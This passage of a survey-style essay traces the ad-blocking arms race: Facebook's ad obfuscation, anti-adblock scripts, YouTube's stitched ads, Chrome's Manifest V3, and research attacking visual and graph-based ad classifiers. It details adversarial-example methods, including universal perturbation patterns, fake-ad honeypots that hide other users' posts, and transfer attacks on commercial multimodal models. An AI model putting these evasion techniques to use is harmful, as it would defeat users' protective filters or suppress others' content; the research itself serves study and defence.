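By 2024 some rules removed ads before the browser drew them. Facebook sends parts of the site as structured data, which code in the browser turns into posts. A type of rule called json-prune deletes chosen entries from this data. One such rule on GitHub looked for entries with an advertising ID, so the language of the label didn't matter. Mistakes still happened, and one user found that uBlock Origin was removing the thumbnails of YouTube links from Facebook posts.

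Facebook's changes also affected people who don't use ad blockers. Blind people often use screen readers, programs that read a page's code and speak the text aloud. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) cites an earlier Quartz report that visually impaired users had gone two years without hearing a "Sponsored" label they could understand. In 2021 Facebook added junk text to accessibility tags, the parts of the code meant for screen readers. Facebook seemed to have kept most screen readers from speaking the junk, but in a test at The Markup, one sometimes read it as an unintelligible word.

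The same change disrupted researchers who collected Facebook's political and commercial ads to study them. Facebook told The Markup that it had not changed the code to block their projects. That may be true, since the researchers identified ads by the same signs as ad blockers did, and the disruption could have been a side effect of targeting the blockers. But the change made ads harder for researchers to identify even though the label looked the same on the screen, which weakens the idea that Facebook could disguise its code without affecting disclosure.

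Blocking Facebook's ads became harder over time. Laura Sophie Dornheim of eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, told Vice that Facebook tried a new workaround every few days in the summer of 2017, and that her company kept finding ways to detect the ads. The next year, Facebook made a more thorough change that took Adblock Plus about a month to solve. The company had around 140 employees, and Dornheim guessed that Facebook had ten times as many developers.

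In August 2026 the uBlock Origin team announced that it would stop trying to block Facebook's ads. Brinkmann (2026) reports in *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads* that the team considered itself too small to keep up with Meta, Facebook's owner. He knew of no other major blocker that had given up on a site. The team invited volunteers to take over, and AdGuard, another blocker, said it would continue to maintain its own Facebook rules.

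Facebook still has to show a label on its ads, and software can still find it, as Narayanan argued. But he was describing what a blocker could do, and the uBlock Origin team gave up because it had to update its rules so often. Facebook can change its code for everyone at once, while the volunteers have to notice the change, work out what happened and test that a new rule doesn't remove ordinary posts.

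### Scripts that detect ad blockers

Publishers that depend on outside ad networks can't easily copy Facebook. Many use an anti-ad-block script, which detects the blocker and can then display a request to turn it off. Zhu and colleagues give a simple example from a real website. The page contains a honeypot, an ad-free box labelled "banner_ads" in the code so that ad blockers will mistake it for an ad. If the box is missing, is empty or has a height of zero, the script displays a message about the ad blocker and sends the visitor to a subscription page.

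Sites can also use requests as honeypots to detect ad blockers. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) found that Business Insider's page requested a file called "advertising.js". If the request failed, the page stored a 30-day cookie marking the visitor as an ad-blocker user. A script that checks before the blocker has finished would miss it. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild* (Mughees, Qian and Shafiq, 2017) describes a sports-streaming site that waited two seconds before checking.

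A filter list can block the request for the detection script, hide the warning, or include an exception that lets the honeypot load so that the script doesn't detect the blocker. Publishers respond by building the script into the page or giving it a new address. Zhu and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts the script's queries about the page and returns the results the script would get without a blocker.

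Estimates of how many sites use these scripts vary enormously, mostly because researchers counted different things:

- Nithyanand and colleagues (2016), in *Ad-Blocking and Counter Blocking*, looked for detection scripts and found them on at least 6.7% of the 5,000 most visited sites. At least one of three popular browser extensions could evade half of the scripts.
- Mughees and colleagues counted only sites that visibly changed when a visitor used a blocker. They found 686 among the top 100,000, or 0.7%. On 165 of these, visitors could not dismiss the message without turning off the blocker or making an exception for the site.
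- The 2018 figure of about 30% for the top 10,000 sites comes from Zhu and colleagues, who counted any script that behaved differently when a blocker was present. For the top 1,000 sites it was 38%, as Marketing Dive reported.

In the sample that Zhu and colleagues checked by hand, more than 90% of the sites that detected blockers did not visibly react. Some switched to other ads, and some only sent statistics to the publisher. All three counts are at least eight years old, so they are weak evidence of how common the scripts are now.

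### Teaching a program to find the scripts

Volunteers have trouble keeping up with these scripts too. Iqbal and colleagues tested two lists written to counter them. One matched something on 8.7% of the top 5,000 sites, but its authors had not updated it since November 2016. The other, made up of sections of EasyList and a related list, matched something on 0.4%. Several researchers therefore tried to find the scripts automatically.

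Mughees and colleagues opened each site once with Adblock Plus and twice without it. They ignored anything that differed between the two visits without a blocker, such as a rotating headline. They trained a classifier on the remaining differences, including new elements, changed text and newly visible boxes, to find sites that detected ad blockers. It had 94.8% precision and 93.1% recall, but it could not find sites that detected blockers silently.

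Iqbal and colleagues analyzed the code without running it. Their classifier learned which terms were typical of detection scripts, such as "clientHeight", a measure of how tall an element is. It caught 99.7% of these scripts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. Iqbal's slides about the study (2017) list 372 detection scripts and 4,021 others in the dataset. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 371 detection scripts and 129 others, so roughly a quarter of the scripts it flagged would be flagged wrongly. This is acceptable if a volunteer checks each script before adding a rule, but not if a blocker acts on the results automatically. On 2,701 detection scripts from live sites, the classifier caught 92.5%.

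A publisher can also disguise the code by renaming things or generating parts of it as the page loads. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how the code behaved with and without a blocker. They modified Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, to record which branch the code took at each "if" statement, then loaded each page both ways and looked for statements where the branch changed. Their system found 87% of the detection scripts in a labelled test set and raised no false alarms.

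A script that detects blockers has to behave differently when one is present. Hiding this difference is much harder than renaming the script's variables. But the system recorded only the most common kinds of branching, so a publisher that knew about it could have written the check another way. None of these studies tested what would happen if publishers tried.

### YouTube joins the ad to the video

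YouTube, which Google owns, both detects ad blockers and changes how it delivers ads. In 2023 it began warning users that ad blockers broke its terms of service, and it threatened to stop playback after three more videos. By autumn it was pressing users around the world to allow ads or pay for Premium, its ad-free subscription. YouTube repeatedly changed its detection code, and the volunteers who maintain uBlock Origin's filter lists wrote new rules to get around it.

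YouTube ads are hard to block by address because they can come from the same servers as the videos. But the page normally gives the video player data describing the video and the ads to play with it. A blocker can use json-prune, the method that volunteers tried on Facebook, to delete the ads from this data. The player then goes straight to the video.

In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock reported that YouTube was testing a way around this by joining ads to the video on its own servers and sending everything as one stream. SponsorBlock is an extension that skips sponsors' messages within videos, using times that other viewers have submitted. The test broke the extension because an ad of unpredictable length moved everything after it to a later time.

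When the ad and the video arrive in a single stream, a blocker has no separate request to block and no separate element to hide. But YouTube's player still needs data on when the ad is playing so that it can label the ad, show a "skip" button and link to the advertiser. It also needs this data to start at the right moment when someone follows a link to the fifth minute of a video. Blockers can look for this data. However, YouTube could withhold the next part of the video until the ad's time had passed. A blocker could then hide the picture and mute the sound, but the viewer would still have to wait.

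### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Google also makes Chrome, so it controls what many of the blockers used on YouTube can do. Under Manifest V3, which replaces Manifest V2, blockers must give the browser their rules in advance and can no longer decide for themselves whether to block each request.

Google announced the change in 2018, citing security, privacy and speed. Some extensions had stolen users' data, inserted ads into pages or used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An extension that only gives the browser a list of rules needs less power over the browser. Google also wanted extensions to work the same way across browsers.

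The makers of ad blockers suspected that Google wanted to protect its advertising revenue. They disputed the argument about speed, and *Privacy vs. Profit* cites an earlier experiment which found that blockers did not noticeably slow the browser down. The security argument is better, since many extensions have far more access than they need. But Manifest V3 still lets extensions watch requests with the user's permission, so it restricts blocking more than spying.

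The new system also limits the number of rules. *Privacy vs. Profit* gives the limits as 30,000 predefined rules for one extension and 330,000 for all extensions in a browser. Google had raised its original limit after complaints. EasyList alone had almost 40,000 blocking and exception rules when Snyder and colleagues counted them, but only about 4,000 ever matched anything in their study. A blocker could therefore lose many rules without most people noticing.

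The experiment in *Privacy vs. Profit* supports this. In November 2024 the researchers began testing old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 sites with ads, and they repeated the test ten times. The average number of ads blocked per site differed by only 0.04, well within chance. The number of trackers blocked did not differ significantly either, except that the new version of Stands blocked about six more per site than the old one. Pages did look slightly worse with the new versions, which more often left visible gaps where ads had been. Of 100 screenshot comparisons, 14 showed gaps only with the new version and two only with the old.

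These results are reassuring for ordinary browsing, but they don't show how well blockers work on YouTube or Facebook. The researchers excluded sites that tried to stop ad blockers, looked only at home pages and may have missed video ads. They also tested each blocker with its default settings, without the custom rules that some people add. Finally, they measured how well the blockers worked at only one time, but the main worry about a site that changes its code every few days is how quickly a blocker can respond.

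Google completed most of the change in 2026. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150 would remove the last setting that kept old extensions running. All About Cookies' *Chrome Just Killed the Last uBlock Origin Workaround* reported that a few would probably keep working until Chrome 151 in July. According to uBlock Origin's GitHub page, Google planned to remove the remaining Manifest V2 extensions from its store on August 31, and Microsoft planned to move ordinary Edge users to the new system by the end of the year.

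uBlock Origin had more than 34 million Chrome users in August 2024, while uBlock Origin Lite, its Manifest V3 version, had about 300,000. Those who want the full version can change browsers. Windows Central's *Chrome and Edge are breaking uBlock Origin* names Firefox and Brave as the browsers that keep it working. Brave also has a blocker of its own, which applies the community's lists directly and so doesn't depend on the rules for extensions. But changing browsers takes some effort, and many people will probably stay with Chrome and use a Manifest V3 blocker.

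### Paying for peace

In 2011 eyeo offered publishers and advertisers a compromise called the Acceptable Ads programme, which allows ads through Adblock Plus if they meet standards for size, placement, animation and labelling. It is on by default, but users can turn it off. Smaller companies take part for free. According to Iqbal and colleagues, large publishers pay about 30% of the extra revenue they earn from the allowed ads.

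The case for the programme is reasonable. Iqbal and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of users said they had installed a blocker because ads were too numerous or disruptive, while only 6% named privacy. Many of the first group might accept a few quiet ads in return for free websites, and the programme would give publishers a reason to make their ads less annoying. Google and Microsoft joined.

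Critics object that eyeo makes money by letting through the ads that people installed its software to stop. The more of them it allows, the more it can earn, and most users never change a default setting. During its 2016 dispute with Adblock Plus, Facebook criticised this practice, although it had an obvious interest in discrediting the company. Dornheim told The Sociable that Facebook's sponsored posts would fail two of the standards because their labels were too faint and the posts took up too much space.

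German courts ruled that both ad blocking and charging for exceptions were legal, as Gamba and colleagues recount. Competition is probably the strongest check on eyeo. uBlock Origin is free and takes no part in the programme, so Adblock Plus users can switch to it if they dislike the ads that Adblock Plus lets through. That check is weaker in Chrome now that the full version of uBlock Origin no longer works there.

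The advertising industry proposed its own compromise in 2017. The Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, published a list of the types of ad that people found unacceptable in its surveys. Since 2019 Chrome has filtered ads for all its users on sites that break these standards. This helps people who have never installed a blocker, and it gives publishers a strong reason to drop the worst formats.

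But Google helps write the standards, enforces them in its own browser and sells more of the advertising they cover than anyone else. Gamba and colleagues note that the coalition had no formal representatives of consumers or of the people who maintain filter lists, and no independent way to challenge its decisions. EasyList's volunteers also make mistakes, but their critics can start a rival list.

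Neither settlement does much for people who use a blocker to avoid tracking or malware, since the standards mainly concern how an ad looks and behaves on the page. For publishers, a compromise may still work better than blocking visitors who use ad blockers. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which blocking these visitors reduced how much they used the site, especially the less loyal ones. When Forbes offered less intrusive ads, it kept more of its audience, and some visitors eventually chose to allow its ads.

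## Ad blockers that look at the page, and images made to fool them

Filter lists rely on addresses and page code, and a publisher can change both without readers noticing. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) proposed a blocker that would ignore both and work only from what appears on the screen, an approach it called perceptual ad blocking. Narayanan was one of the four researchers, and the paper expands his argument that Facebook could not win. Vice later wrote that their tool was supposed to be the "ad blocking superweapon" that ended the arms race.

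### Why it ought to work

Storey and colleagues start from the legal duty to label ads. If software can find the label the way people do, advertisers can't hide it from the software without also hiding it from people. Moving abroad wouldn't help advertisers much, because US regulators can hold a domestic publisher responsible for a foreign partner's misleading ads.

Labels are also harder to change than addresses. An advertiser can defeat a filter rule by moving one file, but the industry would have to approve a new standard to defeat a blocker that recognises a standard label. A filter list takes more work to maintain as the number of websites and ad companies grows, while a perceptual blocker takes more work only as the number of labelling standards grows, and there were few of these. A publisher could keep changing how its ads look, but all its readers would have to put up with the changes,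 including those without a blocker.

Not every ad has a label, though. Storey and colleagues collected 173 ads from 20 news sites and found that 107 used the AdChoices system and 37 had no disclosure at all. They expected the number without disclosure to fall as the industry matured. People also often fail to recognise labelled ads. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 27% of users understood the AdChoices logo. Storey and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter, because a programmer can tell the software what the logo means.

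That is a fair answer, but it means the software detects a particular small picture rather than recognising ads as a person would. The argument works only if the program recognises the logo whenever a person would. Storey and colleagues considered several ways to attack their blocker, including labels distorted like the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and acknowledged that nobody had tested how well it would resist them.

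### Labels, images and screenshots

Their prototype, Ad-Highlighter, was a Chrome extension that soon had about 30,000 users. It marked ads instead of hiding them, which avoided a dispute over the ethics of blocking. To find the AdChoices logo, it compared each image on the page with stored examples and could also read the text in the image. On Facebook, it looked for boxes the size of a post that contained the word "Sponsored" and a link to the company's page about ads. It identified all 50 Facebook ads in a test. On other sites it found 208 of 212 AdChoices ads and raised 3 false alarms.

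But Ad-Highlighter still used the page's code to find images, and assumed each would appear on the screen exactly as the site had stored it. Tramèr and colleagues found that CNN kept several versions of the AdChoices logo in one file and used style rules to show one at a time. Sites do this to reduce the number of requests, but it still fooled Ad-Highlighter. Facebook's tricks with the "Sponsored" label fooled it too. To avoid being fooled in these ways, a blocker has to analyze the page as it appears on the screen.

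*PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) puts an ad classifier inside the browser. When a browser loads an image, it first decodes the file into pixels and then draws them on the screen. Percival examines the pixels between those two steps and erases any image it classifies as an ad, regardless of what address the image came from or what code loaded it. The classifier is a small neural network, trained on 63,000 images. It takes up 1.76 megabytes and processes an image in 11 milliseconds. On images from news sites, it had 97.8% precision and 95.7% recall.

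Percival did much worse on Facebook. During 35 days of ordinary browsing, it caught 70% of the ads, and 22% of the images it blocked were not ads. The researchers estimated that someone who scrolls past 100 images would see about 16 ads. Percival would block 11 or 12 of them, along with 3 or 4 ordinary images. Many of the wrongly blocked images were from posts on companies' own pages, which look like ads because they promote products.

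Sentinel, the third design, takes a screenshot of the whole page and draws a box around each ad. eyeo's *Adblock Plus Re-Invents Ad-Blocking Future Through People-Powered Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from June 2018, presented it as an answer to companies that reinsert ads on pages viewed with ad blockers. Sentinel would learn to find Facebook ads first. To train it, Adblock Plus asked users to send screenshots of their news feeds to a chatbot.

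### Attacks on seven classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether any of these designs could withstand adversarial examples. They chose seven classifiers, including Percival's and two methods from Ad-Highlighter. Since eyeo had not released Sentinel, they trained a substitute with the same type of neural network, YOLOv3, on 2,901 screenshots of news pages. To keep the test fair, the people who built this model did not communicate with those who designed the attacks.

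The test data came from ten popular news sites and consisted of 41 AdChoices logos, 59 frames, and 20 screenshots. Seventeen of the logos included the word "AdChoices", 39 of the frames (boxes that load content from elsewhere) contained ads, and the screenshots showed 30 ads.

| Classifier | What it looks for | Missed before the attack | Largest change allowed | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
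| Average hashing (Ad-Highlighter) | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 3 transparent rows and columns | 100% |
| SIFT | Logo with text | 0 of 17 | 1.5 over the whole image | 100% |
| Text recognition (Ad-Highlighter) | Logo with text | 1 of 17 | 2.0 over the whole image | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on frames | Logo inside an ad | 5 of 29 | 4/255 per pixel | 100% |
| ResNet | Ad images | 21 of 39 | 2/255 per pixel | 100% |
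| Percival | Large ad images | 3 of 33 | 2/255 per pixel | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on screenshots | Ads anywhere on the page | 6 of 30 | Depends on the attack | 95% to 100% |

For SIFT and text recognition, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread a change of 2.0 by this measure evenly over a logo with 1,000 pixel values, each value would change by about 0.06, or 16/255. That is a larger change per pixel than in the attacks on ads, because a small logo has fewer pixels to spread the change over.

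The gradient method described earlier worked against the neural networks, but some of the older techniques required a different attack. One of these, average hashing, shrinks an image to a small grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the average. Tiny changes in brightness rarely alter the result, but adding a few transparent rows and columns does, because they shift the logo relative to the grid without changing how it looks on the page.

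SIFT finds distinctive points, such as corners, and looks for similar points in a stored logo. A point counts as a match only if it resembles one point in the logo clearly more than any other. The attackers repeatedly tried small changes and kept those that reduced this difference, until too few points matched.

The result for ResNet means little by itself, because that classifier had missed more than half the ads before anyone attacked it. Percival and the logo detectors had worked well before the attacks, so their failures are more informative. The seven classifiers also work in very different ways, so the attacks are unlikely to depend on a flaw in just one of them.

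### One mask for many pages

The classifier that processes whole screenshots was the hardest to attack. A publisher controls the page but usually doesn't know which ad will appear, because an auction picks the ad as the page loads. The ad network controls the ad but can't alter the page around it. So neither can prepare a change for one exact screenshot. Even if they could, they would have to handle a million combinations for a thousand ads on a thousand sites.

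Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work on pages the attacker had never seen. For each screenshot, their YOLOv3 model proposes 10,647 boxes that might contain an ad and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. It keeps the boxes above a threshold τ, here 0.5. To hide every ad, the attacker has to push all the boxes below it. The attack measures how far it still has to go with a loss function:

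loss = sum over all boxes of max(confidence − (τ − κ), 0)

The small margin κ keeps the boxes safely below the threshold. Suppose κ is 0.1 and three boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.2. They contribute 0.5, 0.05 and 0, for a loss of 0.55. The attacker uses the gradient to change the picture and shrink the loss. When the loss reaches zero, no box has a confidence above 0.4 and the blocker finds no ads.

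To make the change reusable, the attacker applies the same change to many screenshots and adjusts it to reduce the sum of their losses. Tramèr and colleagues used 200 screenshots of news pages, then tested the result on the 20 screenshots from the ten test sites. No site or ad appeared in both sets.

The result was a faint 20-kilobyte pattern that a publisher can repeat over the whole page at 99% transparency, with clicks passing through to the links underneath. It hid every ad in the test screenshots from the blocker. The attacker has to compute the pattern only once for each version of the blocker, and any publisher can then copy the file. By comparison, the spammers in Lowd and Meek's study needed tens of thousands of test messages to find the words that worked best against a filter.

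A blocker could find and remove transparent layers that cover the entire page, so the researchers also made a strip 40 pixels high to go in the white space under ads on the BBC's site. The strip changed no pixel by more than 3/255 and hid all the ads in their BBC test pages from the blocker.

Finally, they acted as an ad network that can alter only its own ads. They made a single pattern for all the ads on the BBC's site, with a limit of 4/255. The evasion rate is 95% in the paper's results table but 100% in its text and abstract. The test set had 20 BBC screenshots, so the difference is probably a single page.

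They struggled to make a pattern that would hide every ad on every site. They checked which pixels most influenced the model and found that it relied mainly on the layout around an ad, and much less on the ad itself. This made the ad network's job harder, but it also weakens the argument of Storey and colleagues. The model had learned to detect ads in a way quite unlike a person's, so there was no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

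### Making the blocker hide the wrong thing

The same method can make a blocker detect ads that aren't there, if the attacker raises the blocker's confidence in its predicted boxes instead of lowering it. Tramèr and colleagues made a bland honeypot footer that triggered their screenshot classifier on 19 of 20 pages. A version hidden in the header of the BBC's pages worked every time. Percival erased plain-looking white boxes that the researchers had altered in a similar way.

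A blocker can try to hide its changes from the page. Storey and colleagues built one that gave false answers to the page's queries, much like the extension by Zhu and colleagues. It went undetected on 50 sites known to look for blockers. Tramèr and colleagues describe several ways a page could still expose such an extension, for instance by opening a new frame and taking from it a fresh copy of the functions the extension had replaced. But they accept that a blocker built into the browser could change only the picture on the screen, which the page's code could not detect. A honeypot placed on the page only for the blocker to detect is mostly harmless to a blocker of this kind.

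That wouldn't protect ordinary content, however. In another experiment, a fictional Facebook user called Jerry uploads an altered picture. Because the blocker looks at the whole screen, Jerry's picture makes it draw a box around a post by another user, Tom. Tom's post then disappears for everyone who uses the blocker and has both posts on the screen. A website normally doesn't let one user delete another's posts, but the blocker can remove anything on the page, so Jerry can use it to hide Tom's post.

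YOLOv3 allows this because it uses the entire image to decide where each box goes, which makes it faster and more accurate. Din and colleagues objected that Percival judges each image separately, so one picture can't affect another. They are right about Percival, and this is an advantage of its design, but the attack on Tom's post was against the Sentinel-like model.

Ad-Highlighter could click a "Sponsored" link for the user to check whether it led to Facebook's page about ads. When Tramèr and colleagues posted a link to a web page they had titled "Sponsored", Ad-Highlighter tried to open it. The attack failed only because Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow Facebook's link redirects. If it had worked on enough users, an attacker could have flooded a website with visits or generated fake clicks on ads.

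### Ads on the radio

AdblockRadio is an open-source program that detects ads in radio streams and podcasts. It divides the sound into four-second pieces, and a neural network classifies each piece as speech, music or advertising. When an ad starts, the program lowers the volume or changes the station. A filter list couldn't separate out the ads, because the station sends everything as one stream. The station also can't run code on the listener's device, so it can't detect the blocker.

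Tramèr and colleagues added faint noise to the ads in AdblockRadio's own demonstration podcast, and the program no longer detected any of them. The signal was 37 decibels stronger than the noise, or about 5,000 times as powerful. The test shows that the weakness isn't limited to images, but it used only one recording, and the researchers don't report whether the noise would survive compression or a real broadcast.

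### How bad is the blocker's position?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that visual ad blockers work under "essentially *the worst threat model for visual classifiers*". Opponents can study the classifier's code and prepare attacks in advance. The blocker has to respond while the page loads, on an ordinary computer, with few false positives or false negatives. The first version of the paper, which Vice quoted, said that the new arms race "overwhelmingly favors publishers and ad-networks". The final abstract says more cautiously that it "likely disfavors ad-blockers".

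They compare a blocker with a program that solves CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that keep out bots. Such programs do well, even though reading warped letters seems harder than finding a logo. But puzzle designers don't have a copy of the solver to test against, and the solver loses little when it guesses wrong. An ad network can download the blocker and test ads against it, and every wrong guess by the blocker may damage a page.

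Because a blocker has to avoid both kinds of error, it also can't defend itself just by detecting that someone has tampered with an image. The image could be a disguised ad, which the blocker should hide, or a honeypot, which it should leave alone.

Speed may be a smaller problem than the researchers suggest. Reading the text in every image delayed some pages by 14 seconds, but Percival added only about 0.18 seconds to a typical page in Chromium. Defences that examine each image several times would lose much of that speed advantage, though.

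Din and colleagues argued that quick updates could make up for the attackers' access to the model. They trained a replacement for Percival in nine minutes on one graphics processor, and it correctly classified all the images that Tramèr and colleagues had made to fool the original. Because the model is so small, users could download a new one often, and each update would force advertisers to start again.

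This is the best response to the attack, but the test was too easy because the images had been made to fool the old model. An ad network could download the new model as soon as users did and make new images to fool it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that making these images takes far fewer resources than training a classifier. Attackers can also target several models at once. Some of the altered logos fooled both SIFT and text recognition, although the researchers had designed each logo to fool only one of them. Training a classifier on altered images helps mainly against the kinds of alteration included in its training.

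Unlike spammers, publishers can't fill a page with visible junk, because readers would leave. This restriction gives the blocker little protection, since Tramèr and colleagues kept to it and their attacks still succeeded nearly every time. The blocker would have done even worse against attacks that were free to make visible changes.

### What became of Sentinel and Percival

None of the blockers in the study had millions of users. Ad-Highlighter was a research tool that didn't hide anything, and Percival was an experimental change to the browser. No publisher appears to have used adversarial images against an ad blocker, but that is weak evidence about whether the attacks would work, since publishers had no widely used visual classifier to fool. Facebook could defeat the blockers people used at the time by rearranging its page code.

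eyeo gave up on the approach. eyeo's *Project Moonshot*, an account of its later machine-learning work, doesn't mention Sentinel by name, but it describes experiments with screenshots and YOLO that the company "explored but discarded". The system was easy to dodge, and eyeo refers to the research on adversarial attacks. The models were also too heavy to run in a browser, and the same picture could be an ad in one place and ordinary content in another. The company switched to classifying the page's HTML, which it found "much more robust". This is a little surprising, given how easily Facebook changes its HTML, and eyeo doesn't report testing the new models against someone who was trying to fool them.

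Percival came partly from the company behind the Brave browser. In *Updates from Brave Research*, Livshits lists it among the company's academic publications, but his example of research that had reached users is SpeedReader, a reading mode. Percival does not seem to have become part of the ordinary browser.

A later study suggests that it wasn't ready for use, even without attackers. In *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions*, Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier in nearly the same way. It had 95.5% precision and 96.4% recall on the original collection of images. They then tested it on images gathered two to six months later from the same 10,000 popular websites. Recall fell to 87.4% and precision to 48.8%, so more than half of what it flagged was not advertising.

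Part of this drop occurred because ads made up about half of the first collection but only about 22% of the second. When ads are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. But with unchanged error rates, precision would have fallen only to about 86%. The figures imply that the share of harmless images the classifier wrongly flagged rose from about 4.5% to 25%. The researchers also labelled the new collection by hand, whereas a program had produced some of the earlier labels, and this may have made the first result look better than it was.

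Sjösten and colleagues kept the visual classifier but made its output one input among many, along with facts such as the image's dimensions and whether a script had inserted it. The combined classifier had 92% precision and 75% recall. The researchers ran it on their own computers instead of in people's browsers, and used it to write 1,310 new filter rules for websites in Albania, Hungary and Sri Lanka, where few volunteers maintain lists. With these rules, blockers could stop 27% more ads and related files. Because the rules are written in advance, the program can run slowly and people can check the results. Advertisers would still benefit from fooling it, because their ads would take longer to get onto the list.

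The researchers also found a problem that better image recognition could not solve, because whether an image is an ad can depend on context that isn't in its pixels. A picture of shoes is probably an ad beside a news article, but in a shoe shop it is what the visitor came to see. One film forum used real banner ads as its table of contents. People can tell the difference because they know which site they are on and what they want from it.

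### Newer models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, can take in more of that context. In *XBIDetective*, Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested some of them for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They wanted to find pages that browsers display differently, but changing ads interfered. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash screenshots of 1,052 websites and asked whether each contained an ad. It was right 86% of the time, with 70% precision and 90% recall. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. But this task was easier than finding each ad on a page, and nobody was trying to fool the model.

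Newer models can still be fooled, even by attackers who have no copy of them. The usual method is to build the altered image on a substitute model:

- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tried to make one image pass for another. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The best earlier method averaged about 45%.
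- *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that altered images still misled commercial systems after someone had taken a screenshot of them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 compared a picture with its altered copy and answered that they showed different people.
- *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacked OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Images built on a single public model succeeded 13% to 16% of the time. With two public models the rate was 41%, and adding more raised it only to 45%.

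These rates are well below the 100% that Tramèr and colleagues achieved with full access, so keeping the model on a company's server helps. It helps less if the advertiser can test several images and use one that works. None of these experiments tested ad detection, so they are only indirect evidence. But an advertiser only needs the classifier to miss an ad, which is usually easier than making a model mistake one picture for a specific other one.

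A blocker that used a commercial model would also have to send another company pictures of everything on the user's screen, including private messages and bank statements. Many people install blockers to prevent that kind of surveillance. A model that runs on the user's device avoids this, but advertisers can download it too.

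## Ad blockers that classify web requests

When eyeo switched from screenshots to page code, it adopted an approach that researchers had been studying since at least 2014. Such a classifier judges each request before the browser sends it, so it can block tracking code as well as images. Filter lists do this too, but a classifier might recognise a new pattern before a volunteer writes a rule for it. Requests also seemed harder to disguise than images, because an altered address still has to reach the ad server and an altered page still has to work.

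### A page as a graph

*AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) uses a modified version of the Chromium browser that records how each page is built. The record is a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are the page's elements, scripts and network requests, plus the parser, which is the part of the browser that reads the HTML. The arrows show which elements contain others, which scripts created or changed an element, and what triggered each request. If a script writes a second script that then fetches a banner, the graph connects the banner to the first script, even if the advertiser keeps renaming the files.

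Shin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Perturb Once*, illustrate this with a page that contains a single script tag. The tag loads a file from an ad network:

`assets.adnetwork.com/js/ad_30x25.js`

The graph has four nodes in a row (the page body, the script tag, the script and the request) and three arrows between them. AdGraph turns this into a list of features, which are facts about the request that the classifier can use. Content features come from the request itself. Here the address is 42 characters long, including "http://", has no semicolon, and contains "ad" and what looks like a banner size. Structural features describe the graph around the request, such as the number of nodes and arrows, the type of element that made the request and whether a script had changed that element.

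AdGraph calculates 64 features and passes them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Each of its 100 trees applies a series of tests, such as whether the address exceeds a certain length, and then outputs "ad" or "not ad". AdGraph does not distinguish ads from trackers, because so many files both deliver ads and track users.

On 540,341 requests from 8,998 home pages, AdGraph agreed with a combination of eight filter lists 95.33% of the time. The lists blocked only 19% of the requests, so even a browser that blocked nothing would have agreed with them 81% of the time. Measured against the lists, AdGraph had 89.1% precision and 86.6% recall. Two reviewers tried it on 110 sites and found that it seriously disrupted 5.9% of them, about the same as Adblock Plus with the same lists (6.4%). Pages also loaded faster with AdGraph than with Adblock Plus on 78% of sites.

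Iqbal and colleagues expected the structural features to resist evasion, but they didn't test this with an attack. Their expectation was reasonable, because an advertiser can change a content feature by editing the request alone, while changing a structural feature often means altering the neighbouring elements, and then their neighbours.

### From altered numbers to a working page

An attacker can calculate which feature values would make AdGraph accept an ad, but then has to build a web page that has those values, looks the same to readers and still fetches the ad. Zhu, Wang and colleagues wrote a program called A4 that builds such pages (*Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples*, 2021). They assumed that the attacker has AdGraph's training data, knows its features and can query it freely.

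A random forest has no useful gradient, because its output jumps between values instead of changing smoothly. A4 therefore trains a neural network to copy AdGraph's verdicts and uses that network's gradient. For each ad, it repeats five steps:

1. It nudges the feature values in the direction that makes the request look less like an ad.
2. It corrects impossible values. A yes/no feature has to be 0 or 1, and a count can't fall below its original value, because deleting elements might break the page.
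3. It edits the page to match, by adding invisible elements or changing parts of the address.
4. It loads the edited page in a browser and measures all the features again.
5. It asks AdGraph for a verdict, and starts another round if the answer is still "ad".

The fourth step is necessary because one edit can change several features. Adding invisible elements raises the number of nodes, as intended, but also changes the average number of connections between them. The effect depends on whether the new elements are all in one place or spread across the page. A4 tries both placements, and in about a third of its successes only one worked.

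*A4* (2020), an early version of the research, reported that the program fooled AdGraph about 60% of the time. The 2021 paper reported a rate of 81% on a test of 2,000 ads. A single round of the five steps succeeded only 33% of the time. A standard attack that ignored the limits on feature values never succeeded, because it produced values that no page could have.

The 81% covers only ads whose requests are in the page's original HTML, which were about 60% of the ads AdGraph detected. A4 couldn't handle the rest, which came from scripts that ran later. If none of those escaped detection, the overall rate would be about 49%. But Zhu and colleagues showed that structural features were easier to get around than AdGraph's makers had hoped. Changing only the structure fooled AdGraph 59% of the time, compared with 66% for changing only the address.

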